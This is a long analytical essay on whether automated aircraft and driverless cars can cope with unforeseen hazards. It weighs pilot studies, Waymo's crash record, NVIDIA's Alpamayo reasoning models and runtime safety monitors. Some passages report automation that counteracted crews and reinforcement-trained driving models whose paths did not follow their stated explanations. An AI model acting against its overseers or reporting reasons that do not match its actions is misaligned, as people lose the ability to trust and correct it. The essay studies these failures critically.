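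Organisations can prepare for surprises without knowing what they will be. Woods points to companies that run large digital services, some of which deliberately accept small failures even at busy times. Their engineers practise noticing that something is wrong, coordinating with other teams and deciding which functions to save. Afterwards they review each failure without blaming anyone. They expect the next failure to be different, but hope that the same skills will help. An airline cannot experiment like this on passenger flights, but it can in a simulator.

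Woods writes in *Resilience is a Verb* that organisations give three excuses for not making this kind of investment: surprises are rare, the safety record is improving, and people who respond badly do so because they broke the rules. Woods rejects all three. That seems too sweeping about rarity, which is a good reason to spend less on a surprise if the harm would also be small.

Most of the evidence for this theory consists of case studies from hospitals, firefighting, military history and computer operations, which show in detail how people coped or failed to. But it is easy to call a system brittle after it has failed, and case studies cannot establish how often people prevent failures compared with how often they cause them. Aviation has better records, and researchers at NASA have tried to use them.

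### What pilots and controllers do on ordinary flights

Airlines and regulators collect a lot of data on errors and accidents, but very little on what crews do when a flight goes well. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) compares this with a wartime study of bombers. The military planned to add armour where returning aircraft had the most bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that the armour should go where there were none, because aircraft hit in those places had not come back. In the same way, a safety analyst who looks only at accidents sees an unrepresentative sample of what pilots do.

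The researchers interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights and asked each to describe an unplanned or unexpected event from routine operations. They also interviewed 12 air traffic controllers with an average of 33 years' experience. They drew up a list of 17 strategies from the answers and sorted them into four abilities that Erik Hollnagel, another founder of resilience engineering, had proposed.

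| Ability | Examples from the interviews |
|---|---|
| Anticipate | Preparing to abandon a landing in case the aircraft ahead does not leave the runway |
| Monitor | Listening to a crew member's voice for signs of stress or inexperience |
| Respond | Handing tasks to a colleague, or delaying a decision until there is more information |
| Learn | Comparing the situation with similar ones in the past, or teaching another crew member |

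Some of this work helps people in other aircraft. Pilots who had hit a bird reported it on the shared radio frequency, which added to their own workload but warned the crew behind them.

Ten of the 12 controllers said they showed resilience at least once in every session at their position, and a shift has several sessions. Nine said that at least once a week they made traffic decisions that no procedure specified. But these answers are weak evidence, because the researchers had opened the day with a presentation on the principles of resilience, and few people would say they never show resilience just after hearing such a talk.

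Holbrook and colleagues then looked for the same strategies in flight recorder data. They trained a neural network on 1,000 flights, half of which were too fast at 1,000 feet on the way down, to recognise the conditions that tend to come before the excess speed. Among the flights that were not too fast, they looked for moments when the predicted risk rose and then fell. In one case, the aircraft's selected speed was unusually high. The crew reset it, the nose pitched up slightly, and the risk score dropped sharply.

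This is a clever way to look for trouble that somebody prevented, but a recorder cannot show why a pilot acted. The crew may have anticipated the problem or just followed an instruction from air traffic control. The team also presents only two such flights in detail, so the analysis demonstrates a method but does not measure how often pilots prevent trouble.

Data from the recorders are clearer evidence that pilots use their discretion. Before take-off, pilots must move the rudder and other control surfaces through their full range, but they can choose when. In 980 departures from Barcelona, 49 per cent of crews did this at the same right-angled turn, where they could probably see the runway and had no more navigating to do. None did it before starting to taxi. The researchers infer that pilots save the task for a quiet moment. This is plausible, but a habit shared by local crews would produce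 the same pattern.

The study establishes that adapting is a normal part of the job and that safety reports mostly leave it out. But it deals almost entirely with familiar trouble, such as a slow aircraft ahead or bad weather. The NASA data do not test resilience engineers' belief that people who handle small disturbances every day are better prepared for a hazard nobody has foreseen, though that may well be true.

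In *The contribution of pilots to resilience in normal operations*, Billman, Hobbs and colleagues report a later NASA survey of pilots about their most recent flight. They received replies from 25 paid participants and 65 check captains, who are senior pilots. About 21 per cent of the flights were not "textbook", meaning that something required deeper thought from the pilot than just following standard procedures. Pilots mentioned a late change of runway and an aircraft ahead that did not clear the runway. In one case, a controller asked a crew already set up for landing to speed up and descend faster, so they had to partly retract the flaps.

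With about 90 replies, chance alone could move the figure by eight percentage points either way. Only about 22 per cent of the check captains replied, and those with a story to tell may have been the most likely to do so. Billman and colleagues add that pilots may give answers that seem desirable or repeat ideas from their training. They suggest that the survey may be more useful for starting discussions than for measurement.

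The threshold also matters a great deal. *The Contribution of Pilots to Resilience in Normal Operations. Part II*, a November 2024 talk by Billman, Hobbs and colleagues, reports in its abstract that relatively few flights followed the original flight plan exactly. Most deviations evidently required little thought.

### The ratio of 157,000 to one

The most widely repeated figure in this debate comes from a calculation in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, 2019). The calculation used Boeing's count of 244 million jet departures and 388 accidents worldwide from 2007 to 2016. Earlier studies had implicated human error in 70 to 80 per cent of accidents, and Holbrook used 80. The calculation also used a 2013 report by an aviation working group, which found that pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20 per cent of normal flights.

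| | Flights without an accident | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Human action implicated | 48,799,922 | 310 |
| Human action not implicated | 195,199,690 | 78 |
| Total | 243,999,612 | 388 |

Pilots managed a malfunction on about 157,000 flights for each accident involving human error (48.8 million divided by 310). The total of 244 million flights is consistent with *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article from ALPA, the American pilots' union. It gives a rate of one accident in about 629,000 flights, which comes to about 244 million flights for 388 accidents.

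Holbrook called this a thought experiment and used it to show how much human activity safety analysts ignore, which it does well. But ALPA turned it into a claim that pilots "intervened to keep flights safe" 157,000 times for each accident involving human error, and The Air Current, an aviation news site, described it similarly. The calculation does not support this claim, because managing a malfunction may only mean following a checklist for a faulty instrument. Nobody knows how many of the 48.8 million flights would have crashed if the pilots had done nothing.

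Holbrook also applied different standards to the two sides of the ratio, counting every flight with a managed malfunction, however trivial, but counting an error only if it contributed to an accident. Pilots make many errors that do no harm, and including them would greatly reduce the ratio. The ratio is so large mainly because airliners very rarely crash, and the assumed share of accidents involving human error hardly matters. If human error contributed to only 40 per cent of accidents, the ratio would double to about 314,000, and if it contributed to all of them, the ratio would still be about 126,000.

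Pilots did more good than harm if more than one in 157,000 of their interventions prevented an accident. If the true share were one in 10,000, pilots would have prevented about 4,900 accidents in ten years, nearly 16 times as many as their errors contributed to. The true share seems very likely to be above the break-even point, since some malfunctions are dangerous if nobody deals with them. This is a good argument against removing pilots without replacing them, but no one proposes that. Comparing pilots with an automated system would require knowing how many of the malfunctions the system could also have managed, and the data do not show this.

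It is also unclear how many of the malfunctions were new to the designers. If most had a checklist, the designers had foreseen them and the pilots were following a plan. The ratio is therefore weak evidence about unknown unknowns, and individual emergencies are better evidence.

### Steering an airliner with its engines

In July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines flight 232, a DC-10, broke apart in flight. The debris disabled all three hydraulic systems, so the pilots could not move the rudder or any other control surface. No procedure existed for this, because the designers had thought that losing all three systems was practically impossible. The crew radioed the airline's maintenance staff, who had nothing to suggest.

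The crew found that they could still turn the aircraft by giving one of the two remaining engines more power than the other. A flight instructor who happened to be travelling as a passenger came forward and worked the throttles. The aircraft kept pitching slowly up and down, and the crew learned by trial and error to change the thrust before each swing. They reached the runway at Sioux City, Iowa, where the aircraft broke up on landing. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived.

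The crew drew on several of the abilities in the NASA list, none of which required them to have met the failure before. They realised quickly that the aircraft no longer worked as they had been trained to expect. They knew enough about how it flew to see another use for the engines, and they experimented, watching the results closely. They recruited help and divided up the work.

The case does not show that people can be relied on to do the same again. The crew were lucky to have a fourth experienced pilot on board. Four years earlier, the pilots of Japan Airlines flight 123 had also lost all their hydraulics and tried to steer with the engines. They kept the aircraft in the air for about half an hour before it hit a mountain, killing 520 people. Both crews performed remarkably, but a safety case could not give much weight to a safeguard with that record.

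Software might do better. In *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a report for NASA, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues at Honeywell and SRI International (2018) suggest that an automated aircraft could use an adaptive controller to steer with its engines, as the United crew did. They add that nobody could certify this as safe. That is a serious objection for an engineer, though it hardly matters to passengers whose aircraft has no hydraulics.

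### People as a cause of accidents

In 2016 the taxi company Uber argued that air taxis should become fully autonomous as quickly as possible, because pilot error was a leading cause of deaths. This argument is weak as it stands, because people will contribute to most accidents as long as they fly most aircraft, whether or not machines would have fewer accidents.

The rate of human error can also change. Scientific American's *Cleared for Takeoff* reports that mishaps involving pilot error fell from 14.2 per 10 million flights in 1983–1987 to 8.5 in 1998–2002. Mishaps linked to flawed decisions and to poor interaction between crew members each fell by about 70 per cent. Better training and teamwork are possible reasons, as people who want to keep pilots can argue, but so are better warning systems, which people who want to replace pilots can cite.

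A harder problem for the resilience engineers is that automation may weaken the human abilities they rely on. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. The operator must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching something that almost never goes wrong, and their skills fade without use. When the machine fails, an operator who is out of practice and may not have been paying attention has to handle an unusual and difficult situation. The more reliable the machine, the less practice the operator gets, so a very good automated system may need more spending on training than a mediocre one.

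Alves and colleagues discuss the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, which closely fits this description. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The recommended response was to hold pitch and thrust constant, which is difficult in cloud and turbulence at high altitude, where the margin between flying too slowly and too fast is small. The automatic throttle had locked the thrust, but the pilot who was flying disabled the lock. He misread the situation and kept the aircraft stalled until it hit the ocean, killing everyone on board.

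The blocked tubes were a known hazard with a known response, so the crew's problem should have been easier than the one facing the crew of flight 232. One accident cannot show how much of their confusion was due to automation, and crews have misread their instruments in much less automated aircraft. Alves and colleagues cite a 1978 Air India crash as an example of a pilot sticking to a wrong assessment despite a colleague's attempts to correct it. Human adaptability varies widely between crews.

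In *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, Holbrook and Null (2023) reply that some of these failures come from designs meant to protect the system from human error. Designers who study only people's mistakes build machines that keep people out, so people cannot step in effectively when needed. Holbrook and Null call humans the only demonstrated reliable source of behaviour that produces safety, and warn that removing them before understanding what they do adds unknown risks.

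This is a reasonable answer to a half-automated cockpit, where designers can give pilots more practice and more to do. It is less convincing as an argument against full automation, because Bainbridge's ironies arise when a person has to take over from the machine, and a machine that never needed this would avoid them. "Only demonstrated" also describes the past, and it will become less true if driverless vehicles build a long record of handling surprises without a person on board. For now, robotaxi companies still depend partly on remote assistance.

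### Adaptability that hides bad designs

Billman and colleagues also caution that "human adaptability can enable bad designs and bad procedures to persist". For example, if an approach route regularly brings aircraft in too high and too fast, good pilots will correct for it. Because the flights land safely, nobody files a report and the route stays unchanged, so a tired crew may later fail to make the correction on a difficult night.

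Such mismatches appear to be common. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports, in which only 12.4 per cent fully followed the published heights and path of the arrival route. Some crews may have been avoiding storms or following a controller's instructions. Even so, an assurance argument that assumes people follow the procedure would be wrong about most of these flights.

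Software that follows the written procedures exactly will not make the pilots' undocumented corrections, so replacing pilots with it may expose problems that have been there for years.

The obvious remedy is to record these corrections, but the people who make them often see nothing to report. The controllers told Holbrook and colleagues that adapting was "what they get paid to do", and that they would be reluctant to report it unless they had done something extraordinary. The researchers recommended that organisations encourage such reports and train observers to look for good practice as well as errors. Several airlines, including American, Southwest, Japan Airlines and Cathay Pacific, now run such programmes. If these work, adaptation could help people find unknown hazards as well as survive them, because each correction shows where the design did not match real conditions.

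### Woods on AI agents

*When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) applies the theory to AI agents, software that pursues goals with some independence. The slides start from a 1950 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener about literal-minded machines. Such a machine acts correctly according to its model of the world but cannot detect whether that model matches the world it is in. Woods calls the result "strong and wrong". As agents become more capable and people give them more authority, their mistakes have larger consequences.

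Woods is mainly concerned with many agents and people working together. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud computing service cut off many services that appeared unrelated, and Woods counts three more large outages in the following month or so. Woods fears that agents will add more hidden connections of this kind. The slides recommend testing whether agents and people can still coordinate after a disruption to their work, and showing people what each agent is about to do.

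The evidence in the slides comes mainly from older automation. Rayo and colleagues re-examined 18 aviation incidents and accidents and found that automated systems sometimes counteracted the crew's attempts to fix a problem or hid another system's misbehaviour. In some cases, one system compensated for another's fault until the aircraft was in such an unusual state that the crew had more trouble recovering it. Crews were also central to fixing the problems, usually by changing which systems were on and what each was doing.

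The 18 cases are all ones in which something went wrong, so they cannot show whether automation does more harm than good. A modern AI agent may also notice that its model no longer fits the situation when an autopilot would not. Woods's warning depends on whether agents do notice this. An agent that can notice it and build a better model is not literal-minded in Wiener's sense.

### Automation that cannot hand over

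Alves and colleagues considered what would happen if an automated system replaced one of an airliner's two pilots. Today, automation disconnects when conditions go beyond what regulators have certified it for, and the crew takes over. But a lone pilot might be fighting a cockpit fire at that moment. They conclude that the machine must "never give up", even in conditions for which nobody can certify it.

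Alves and colleagues see three ways to build such a machine. Engineers could write detailed rules for every phase of flight, or train the system on how human pilots behave. They think both would probably be brittle in circumstances nobody had foreseen. Other researchers had shown that a learned system could master emergency procedures, but Alves and colleagues object that such systems "learn only the ones they have seen". The third option is to give the machine a model of a complete flight and let it work out what to do as events unfold.

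That judgment is from 2018, when learned systems had much narrower training, and it may be out of date. The paper's point about evidence has held up better. A pilot's skill includes a great deal of unwritten knowledge, so engineers have no specification for checking whether a machine has acquired it.

They suggest having a separate program monitor the aircraft, the automation and the human pilot against a model of safe flight. One rule in the model might be that the landing gear should be up above 5,000 feet, except in an emergency. Such rules are much easier to check than a program that has to decide how to fly. As a rough target, the monitor should miss no more than one in ten of the dangerous conditions that the pilot and automation fail to prevent, and give no more than about one false alarm per aircraft per year. They admit that they chose the first figure arbitrarily.

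A monitor like this would catch a surprise that broke one of its rules, whatever the cause. But it might also raise an alarm if a crew steered with the engines, since nobody writing rules for safe flight would have thought to allow that. Alves and colleagues would let a human pilot override the alarm and record the disagreement so that engineers could improve the model, but they would not let the automated system override it.

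Alves and colleagues deal with unknown unknowns in the safety case itself. Normally, they want the people who write and approve it to be so thorough that no new information would change their conclusion. In an unpredictable environment, they would accept a catch-all claim that there may be hazards nobody has identified. No evidence can support such a claim, so it leaves a gap in the argument. They think the gap should be visible, although they would prefer engineers to improve the system until no unknowns remain. That goal looks unattainable for a car on a public street.

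If the machine cannot hand over control to a person, they see two difficult options. Engineers can program it conventionally and try to show that it will keep flying safely in "almost all" circumstances. Or they can let it adapt, in which case some of the evidence for its safety will have to come from calculations it makes during the flight.

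## The view that learned systems can supply that adaptability

Many developers of driverless cars expect a system with broad enough training to cope with a new situation much as a person does, by relating it to things it already knows. Alves and colleagues objected in 2018 that learned systems can handle only the emergencies they have already seen, but these developers think that is no longer true.

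Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-car company May Mobility, explained the idea to Tech Brew using the example of a 16-year-old who has just finished driving lessons and has seen very little of the road, but can reason through unfamiliar situations. He compares collecting every edge case to a game of Pokémon, and thinks it works badly because the tail is so long that a car always meets something new. He thinks a system that memorises needs hundreds of millions of miles of data, while one that understands how the world works and how people behave needs much less. Olson accepts Koopman's premise about the heavy tail, but sees it as an argument for building systems that can reason.

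### Why a learned system might cope with something new

A neural network applies its learned parameters to whatever the cameras record, rather than looking up its training examples. Nearly every pedestrian a car passes is new to it, yet it detects most of them. So everyone agrees that learned systems generalise to some extent, but they disagree about whether this ability extends to a pedestrian in a mirrored costume, or an object unlike anything in the driving data.

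Developers can extend this adaptability by training on more than driving data. A fleet may never have recorded a burning car in its lane, but the internet has many pictures and descriptions of burning cars. A model trained on these may have a basis for avoiding one.

A fleet can also share what it learns, whereas each human driver starts as a beginner. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a cycle in which an automated program called the Critic flags poor driving anywhere in the fleet. Waymo then generates better responses to the same events, uses them as training data, and tests the retrained software in simulation before releasing it to the cars. The company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that driving with nobody at the wheel reveals new situations that a human driver might handle without noticing. Billman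 and colleagues had the same concern about pilots whose skill hides a bad procedure.

Finally, people who hold this view think automated cars should be compared with human drivers, who often handle surprises badly. Some are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This is a good argument for releasing the cars, but it would hold even if they were not adaptable, because a car that handled surprises worse than an alert person could still save lives by avoiding ordinary crashes.

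### From camera images to a path

Older driverless cars use separate programs to detect objects, predict where they will go, and plan a path. Engineers decide what information each program passes on, so if the detector can report only cars, cyclists and pedestrians, it cannot identify a sofa in the road to the planner.

An end-to-end model replaces this chain with neural networks trained together. It takes in recent camera images and a record of the car's speed and turning. It converts each image into lists of numbers representing parts of the scene, combines them across cameras and over time, and produces a path for the next few seconds. Ordinary control software then steers and brakes to follow the path, and the process repeats with new images.

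Developers usually train such a model to imitate recorded human driving, adjusting its parameters until its path is close to the driver's. The recordings show what the driver did but not why. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA about its own driving model, describes end-to-end models as brittle in rare and dangerous situations, where there are few examples to imitate.

Alpamayo-R1 is a vision-language-action model. Its developers started with a model already trained on images and text, and added driving data. They also prepared 700,000 short video clips with written explanations that connect a visible cause to a driving decision. When the model drives, it first generates an explanation of this kind, for instance that the car is moving right to avoid construction barriers. A second network then calculates the path from the images and the explanation, starting with random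 values for acceleration and steering and refining them in ten steps. The path has 64 points, a tenth of a second apart.

Suppose a car controlled by each kind of model encounters a burning car. The end-to-end model needs training recordings of drivers avoiding burning cars, or at least something similar. The vision-language-action model might combine what it learned separately. It learned from pictures and text to associate flames with danger, and from driving data to stop or turn round when the way ahead is dangerous, so only the combination is new. But every step has to work, including the last one, from the explanation to the movement of the car.

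Waymo combines a fast component with a slow one. The fast component merges camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. The slow component is a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and then adapted to driving. In Waymo's example, the lanes beside a burning vehicle may be physically clear, so the fast component detects no obstacle there, but the slow one can prompt the car to take another route. Waymo's largest models are too big to run in a car, so engineers train smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour.

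Waymo does not let a vision-language model drive by itself. In August 2026 Waymo wrote that such models help in situations far outside the standard training data, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand after a collision. But it called them "too slow for real-time control" and said they lack spatial awareness. Waymo also considers a pure end-to-end system too opaque to trust, so a separate safety system checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws.

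NVIDIA is more optimistic about speed. It reports driving a car through city streets with Alpamayo-R1, which took 99 milliseconds to produce a path. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduces a later model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, which takes 160 to 190 milliseconds on a computer designed for cars. A car at 25 miles per hour travels about two metres in that time, so the delay is tolerable in town.

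The model is fast partly because it is small, with 2 billion parameters, and NVIDIA says preserving reasoning quality in a smaller model is a key challenge. The model also saves computing time by generating an explanation only when one is needed. If it treated an unusual scene as routine, it would drive through without generating the explanation that was supposed to help.

### Tests on rare scenes

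*WOD-E2E* describes a public benchmark built by the Waymo researchers who searched 6.4 million miles of driving for unusual events. It contains 4,021 driving segments, with 2,037 for training and 1,505 for the final test. The events include animals on the road, cyclists losing control and emergency vehicles blocking the way. Some of the test segments come from cities absent from the training set.

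Each model receives camera images up to a critical moment and predicts a path for the next five seconds. Human raters have scored three possible paths out of ten, deducting two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or slow progress. A model whose path stays close to a rated one receives that path's score. The score falls as the distance grows, but never below four.

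| Model | Generates reasoning in words first? | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Yes | 7.99 |
| UniPlan | No | 7.78 |
| HMVLM | Yes | 7.74 |
| DiffusionLTF | No | 7.72 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.56 |
| Swin-Trajectory | No | 7.54 |

The best and second-worst of these models both reason in words. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also found that scores on this test varied more among models with language than among those without it. The table cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, because the six models had different training data and Poutine's developers rewarded it in training for scoring high on this measure.

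Each path in this test is predicted from a recording and no car drives it, so a small error cannot grow into a larger one as it could on a road. The researchers also found most of the segments by searching for listed categories of event, so the test mostly covers rare situations that somebody had already thought of.

*Alpamayo-R1* has a better-controlled comparison. NVIDIA trained two versions of the same model on the same clips, one to produce only a path and the other to produce an explanation first. Each version proposed six paths per scene, and the error was the average distance between the best of them and the human driver's path. The explanations reduced this error from 0.83 to 0.79 metres (about 5 per cent) on ordinary scenes from places outside the training data, and from 0.99 to 0.87 metres (about 12 per cent) on difficult scenes. Reasoning therefore helped more where the driving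 was harder, as supporters of these models would predict.

That test also used recordings. NVIDIA then had the two versions drive a simulated car through 75 difficult 20-second scenes. The version without explanations left the road in 17 per cent of scenes (give or take 3), and the version with them in 11 per cent (give or take 2), or roughly 13 scenes against 8. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4 to 3 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error.

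The simulation method limits what this result can show about surprises. The other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the car did. The researchers also excluded any event in which the car was more than four metres from its original path, because the simulated images become less reliable there. An improvised long detour round an unfamiliar danger therefore could not count in the car's favour.

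NVIDIA's experiments with reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, bear more directly on whether sound reasoning leads to good driving. Another AI model graded the driving model's explanations from 0 to 5, and a simple program checked whether each planned path matched its explanation.

| What the developers rewarded | Grade for the explanation | Paths that matched the explanation | Close encounters |
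|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| Good explanations | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| Good explanations and matching paths | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| Good explanations, matching paths and safety | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

When the developers rewarded only good explanations, the explanations improved but the paths matched them less often. In one example from before this training, the explanation correctly had the car accelerate after a stop sign, but the path stopped halfway and never resumed. Rewarding paths that matched their explanations fixed much of the problem, but about one path in six still differed from its explanation or had an explanation that the program could not interpret. Developers therefore cannot assume that the car will follow a sensible explanation.

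The later model had more of this training. NVIDIA reports that practice in a simulator, where the car's actions affect what happens next, improved Alpamayo 2 Edge's simulated driving performance by 48.9 per cent. The gain is large, but the overall score does not separate familiar scenes from unfamiliar ones.

The 2026 study *When and How Severely* tested how the performance of a 10-billion-parameter version of Alpamayo R1 declines as its camera images degrade. The researchers altered each of 1,996 real driving clips in eight ways, using four levels of random noise, two levels of fog, one darkening and one brightening. They then compared the model's output for each altered clip with its output for the original. On average, the path error stayed within 15 per cent of normal up to the second-highest noise level.

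Some of the changes were much larger than average. In 34 per cent of the 15,968 comparisons, the model's explanation changed, and the path then moved 5.3 times as far as when the explanation stayed the same. The path shifted as much when a single word changed as when the whole explanation did. The type of scene mattered more. At stop signs and traffic lights, about 12 per cent of the cases with a changed explanation fell into the two most severe groups of path change, compared with 3 per cent when the car was keeping to its lane. The researchers think this is because switching between stopping and going changes the path a great deal.

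Noise and fog are known hazards, so the study does not test unknown unknowns directly. It also covers only one model and measures changes in a predicted path, not collisions. But it reveals a weakness in the argument from the burning car. If fog can change a model's explanation of an ordinary junction, a model may also misread a strange scene before it can apply any of its knowledge about the world.

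### Waymo's crash record

The best evidence from real roads is Waymo's crash record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The first three rows below are calculated from Waymo's published rates and differences, and the other rows are Waymo's own counts.

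| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% |
| Injury, between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
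| Injury to a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

These figures include crashes that were someone else's fault. To calculate the human rate, Waymo's researchers take police-reported crashes and official estimates of distance driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They keep only passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo uses, excluding freeways. They then give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crashes are more common in dense areas.

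Drivers do not report every crash to the police, but Waymo has to report even minor contact. The researchers therefore raise the human rate for injury crashes, using a government estimate that 32 per cent go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo does not apply the correction to airbag crashes, where the reduction is also 82 per cent, so the finding that Waymo has fewer crashes does not depend on it.

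Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers. The latest, by Kusano and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. The current figures come from applying the same method to nearly five times the distance. Waymo publishes the underlying data, and its crash reports are public under a federal order, so others can repeat the calculation.

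In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman questions comparing a new robotaxi full of safety features with an average that includes drunk drivers, teenagers and 20-year-old cars. Insurance data address the part of this objection that concerns older cars. According to Waymo, a study of 25 million miles found that the company's cars had 86 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 90 per cent fewer for bodily injury than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference.

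Excluding drunk and distracted drivers from the comparison is harder, because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The record is strong evidence that replacing average drivers with Waymo's cars prevents injuries on these streets. But much of the gain may come from eliminating drunk and distracted driving, so the record does not establish that the cars handle the unexpected better than an alert driver would.

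The newsletter Understanding AI examined 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes when the fleet had driven 96 million miles. The crash most clearly Waymo's fault happened in Austin when a front wheel came off, which was a mechanical failure rather than a software error. The finding counts in Waymo's favour, but Koopman argues that blame is the wrong test, and that if another driver runs a red light, a safety engineer should ask whether the robotaxi could have stopped in time. Quartz (2026) reported that analysts had other reservations, including that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

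### What the record shows about surprises

The cars had 182 injury crashes in 271 million miles, far fewer than human drivers would have had. That total includes any crashes caused by unforeseen hazards. If removing the driver had exposed many frequent, harmful unknowns, they should have shown up in it. The total is therefore evidence against the most pessimistic predictions, of a kind that no laboratory test could provide.

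The total does not show how well the cars handle surprises. Koopman's imaginary car, with one unsafe surprise per million miles, would have had about 271 over this distance. Waymo's cars may have met fewer than that, or they may have met many more and got through nearly all of them, and the crash count would be the same in both cases.

Waymo's newer cities offer some evidence that the cars' driving skill transfers to new places. Injury crashes were 84 per cent below the human rate in Austin and 87 per cent below it in Atlanta, similar to the reduction in the older cities, though the cars had driven only 21 million miles in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. But none of the five places in the comparison gets appreciable snow, so the results are only weak evidence of how the cars would drive in a blizzard. The comparison also excludes freeways, because Waymo had driven too few miles on them.

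There is much less evidence on deaths. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would be hard to distinguish from luck. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to draw a conclusion and counts deaths together with serious injuries. By the rule of three, a hazard that has never occurred in this distance could still occur as often as once every 90 million miles. If it killed one person each time, it alone would cause about as many deaths per mile as all human driving did in RAND's figures.

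Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers now cause. The study cannot reveal new kinds of fatal crash that only a computer would cause, because it included only crashes that happened with people driving.

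The record also combines miles driven by many versions of the software. Waymo does this because splitting them by version would leave too few miles for each, and it points out that most of the miles are recent. But Koopman warns that an update could introduce a serious problem that earlier driving would not have revealed.

The record is also weak evidence about events that affect a whole fleet at once, because hundreds of millions of miles may include very few large blackouts. It also omits dangerous behaviour that injures nobody. If a car passes a stopped school bus or drives into floodwater, Waymo's table doesn't include the event unless a crash follows.

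Finally, the record covers Waymo's cars and remote staff together. Waymo says remote assistance is part of why it has been able to expand safely. When a car signaled for help with an unusual scene and then drove on without a crash, a person may have supplied the adaptability. The crash figures do not show how often this happened, so resilience engineers can cite part of the record as evidence for their own view.

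### Whether machines have common sense

Koopman doubts that more training will close the gap, because machine learning "has no common sense" and is "uneven at best" at imitating it. Koopman expects artificially generated training data to help with some unusual combinations, but not enough.

One of Koopman's drives illustrates the argument. A person was standing at the side of the road and a dog was in the middle of it, with what looked like a clear gap between them. Koopman felt that something was wrong and slowed down. The dog turned out to be standing on its hind legs, which made sense only if it was straining against something. A thin cable leash, invisible from the car, ran across the gap. A car that detected the person and the dog perfectly and steered between them would have caught the leash.

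Koopman's statement is out of date as a claim about all machine learning. By late 2026, general-purpose models could solve open research problems in mathematics, and everyday inferences like the one about the leash are much easier. A good model shown a clear photograph of the dog and asked why it was standing like that would very probably suggest a leash. Large models also make reasonable judgments about driving. *Alpamayo-R1* used OpenAI's GPT-5 to check whether explanations of driving decisions identified the right causes, and its assessments matched human evaluators' 92 per cent of the time.

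But none of this evidence comes from real-time physical control. A model can take hours to solve a mathematical problem, and GPT-5 assessed written explanations of recorded clips. A driver has to notice from a distance, without a prompt, that something is odd about the dog on its hind legs, and act before reaching the gap.

Most tests of driving models also did not put the model in control of a real car. The Waymo challenge, NVIDIA's measurements of path error and the noise study all used recordings, and the 75 difficult scenes were simulated. NVIDIA did drive a real car with Alpamayo-R1, but a successful demonstration does not establish a failure rate. Waymo's record comes entirely from real-time control on public roads, but it covers years of driving with many software versions and does not separate the contribution of the vision-language model from that of the faster components, the safety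 checks or the remote staff.

Koopman's milder phrase, "uneven at best", still fits the models small enough to run in a car. Their explanations do not always match their driving, and fog or noise can change both. Better training has already reduced these weaknesses, so they may not last. There is now strong evidence that a large model has common sense, but only weak evidence that a car can use it in a fraction of a second.

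A car might not always need to be that quick. Koopman slowed down first and worked out the leash afterwards. Waymo's combination of fast and slow components could in principle do the same, with the fast one reducing speed while the slow one interprets the scene. For that to work, the car has to react to the dog as odd before it identifies the leash.

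## Can a learned system recognise an unfamiliar situation and get help in time?

If a car could reliably recognise an unfamiliar situation and then reach safety, nobody would need to identify the danger beforehand. One response would cover all of Koopman's 100,000 kinds of surprise, and a gap in the engineers' list of hazards would matter much less. The five views disagree about whether a car can do this. Koopman thinks it must be able to, but considers the problem far from solved. Proponents of learned systems expect cars to manage it, increasingly without human help. Resilience engineers expect that someone will still have to respond to a car's requests for help.

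Burton and McDermid (2023) argue in *Closing the gaps* that a system completely ignorant of some relevant part of the world is also unaware of its ignorance. The remedy therefore has to come from outside the system, such as from a separate program that monitors the driving model or a person contacted remotely. But engineers often build the monitoring program from the same data as the model, so it may have the same blind spots.

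### How a detector works

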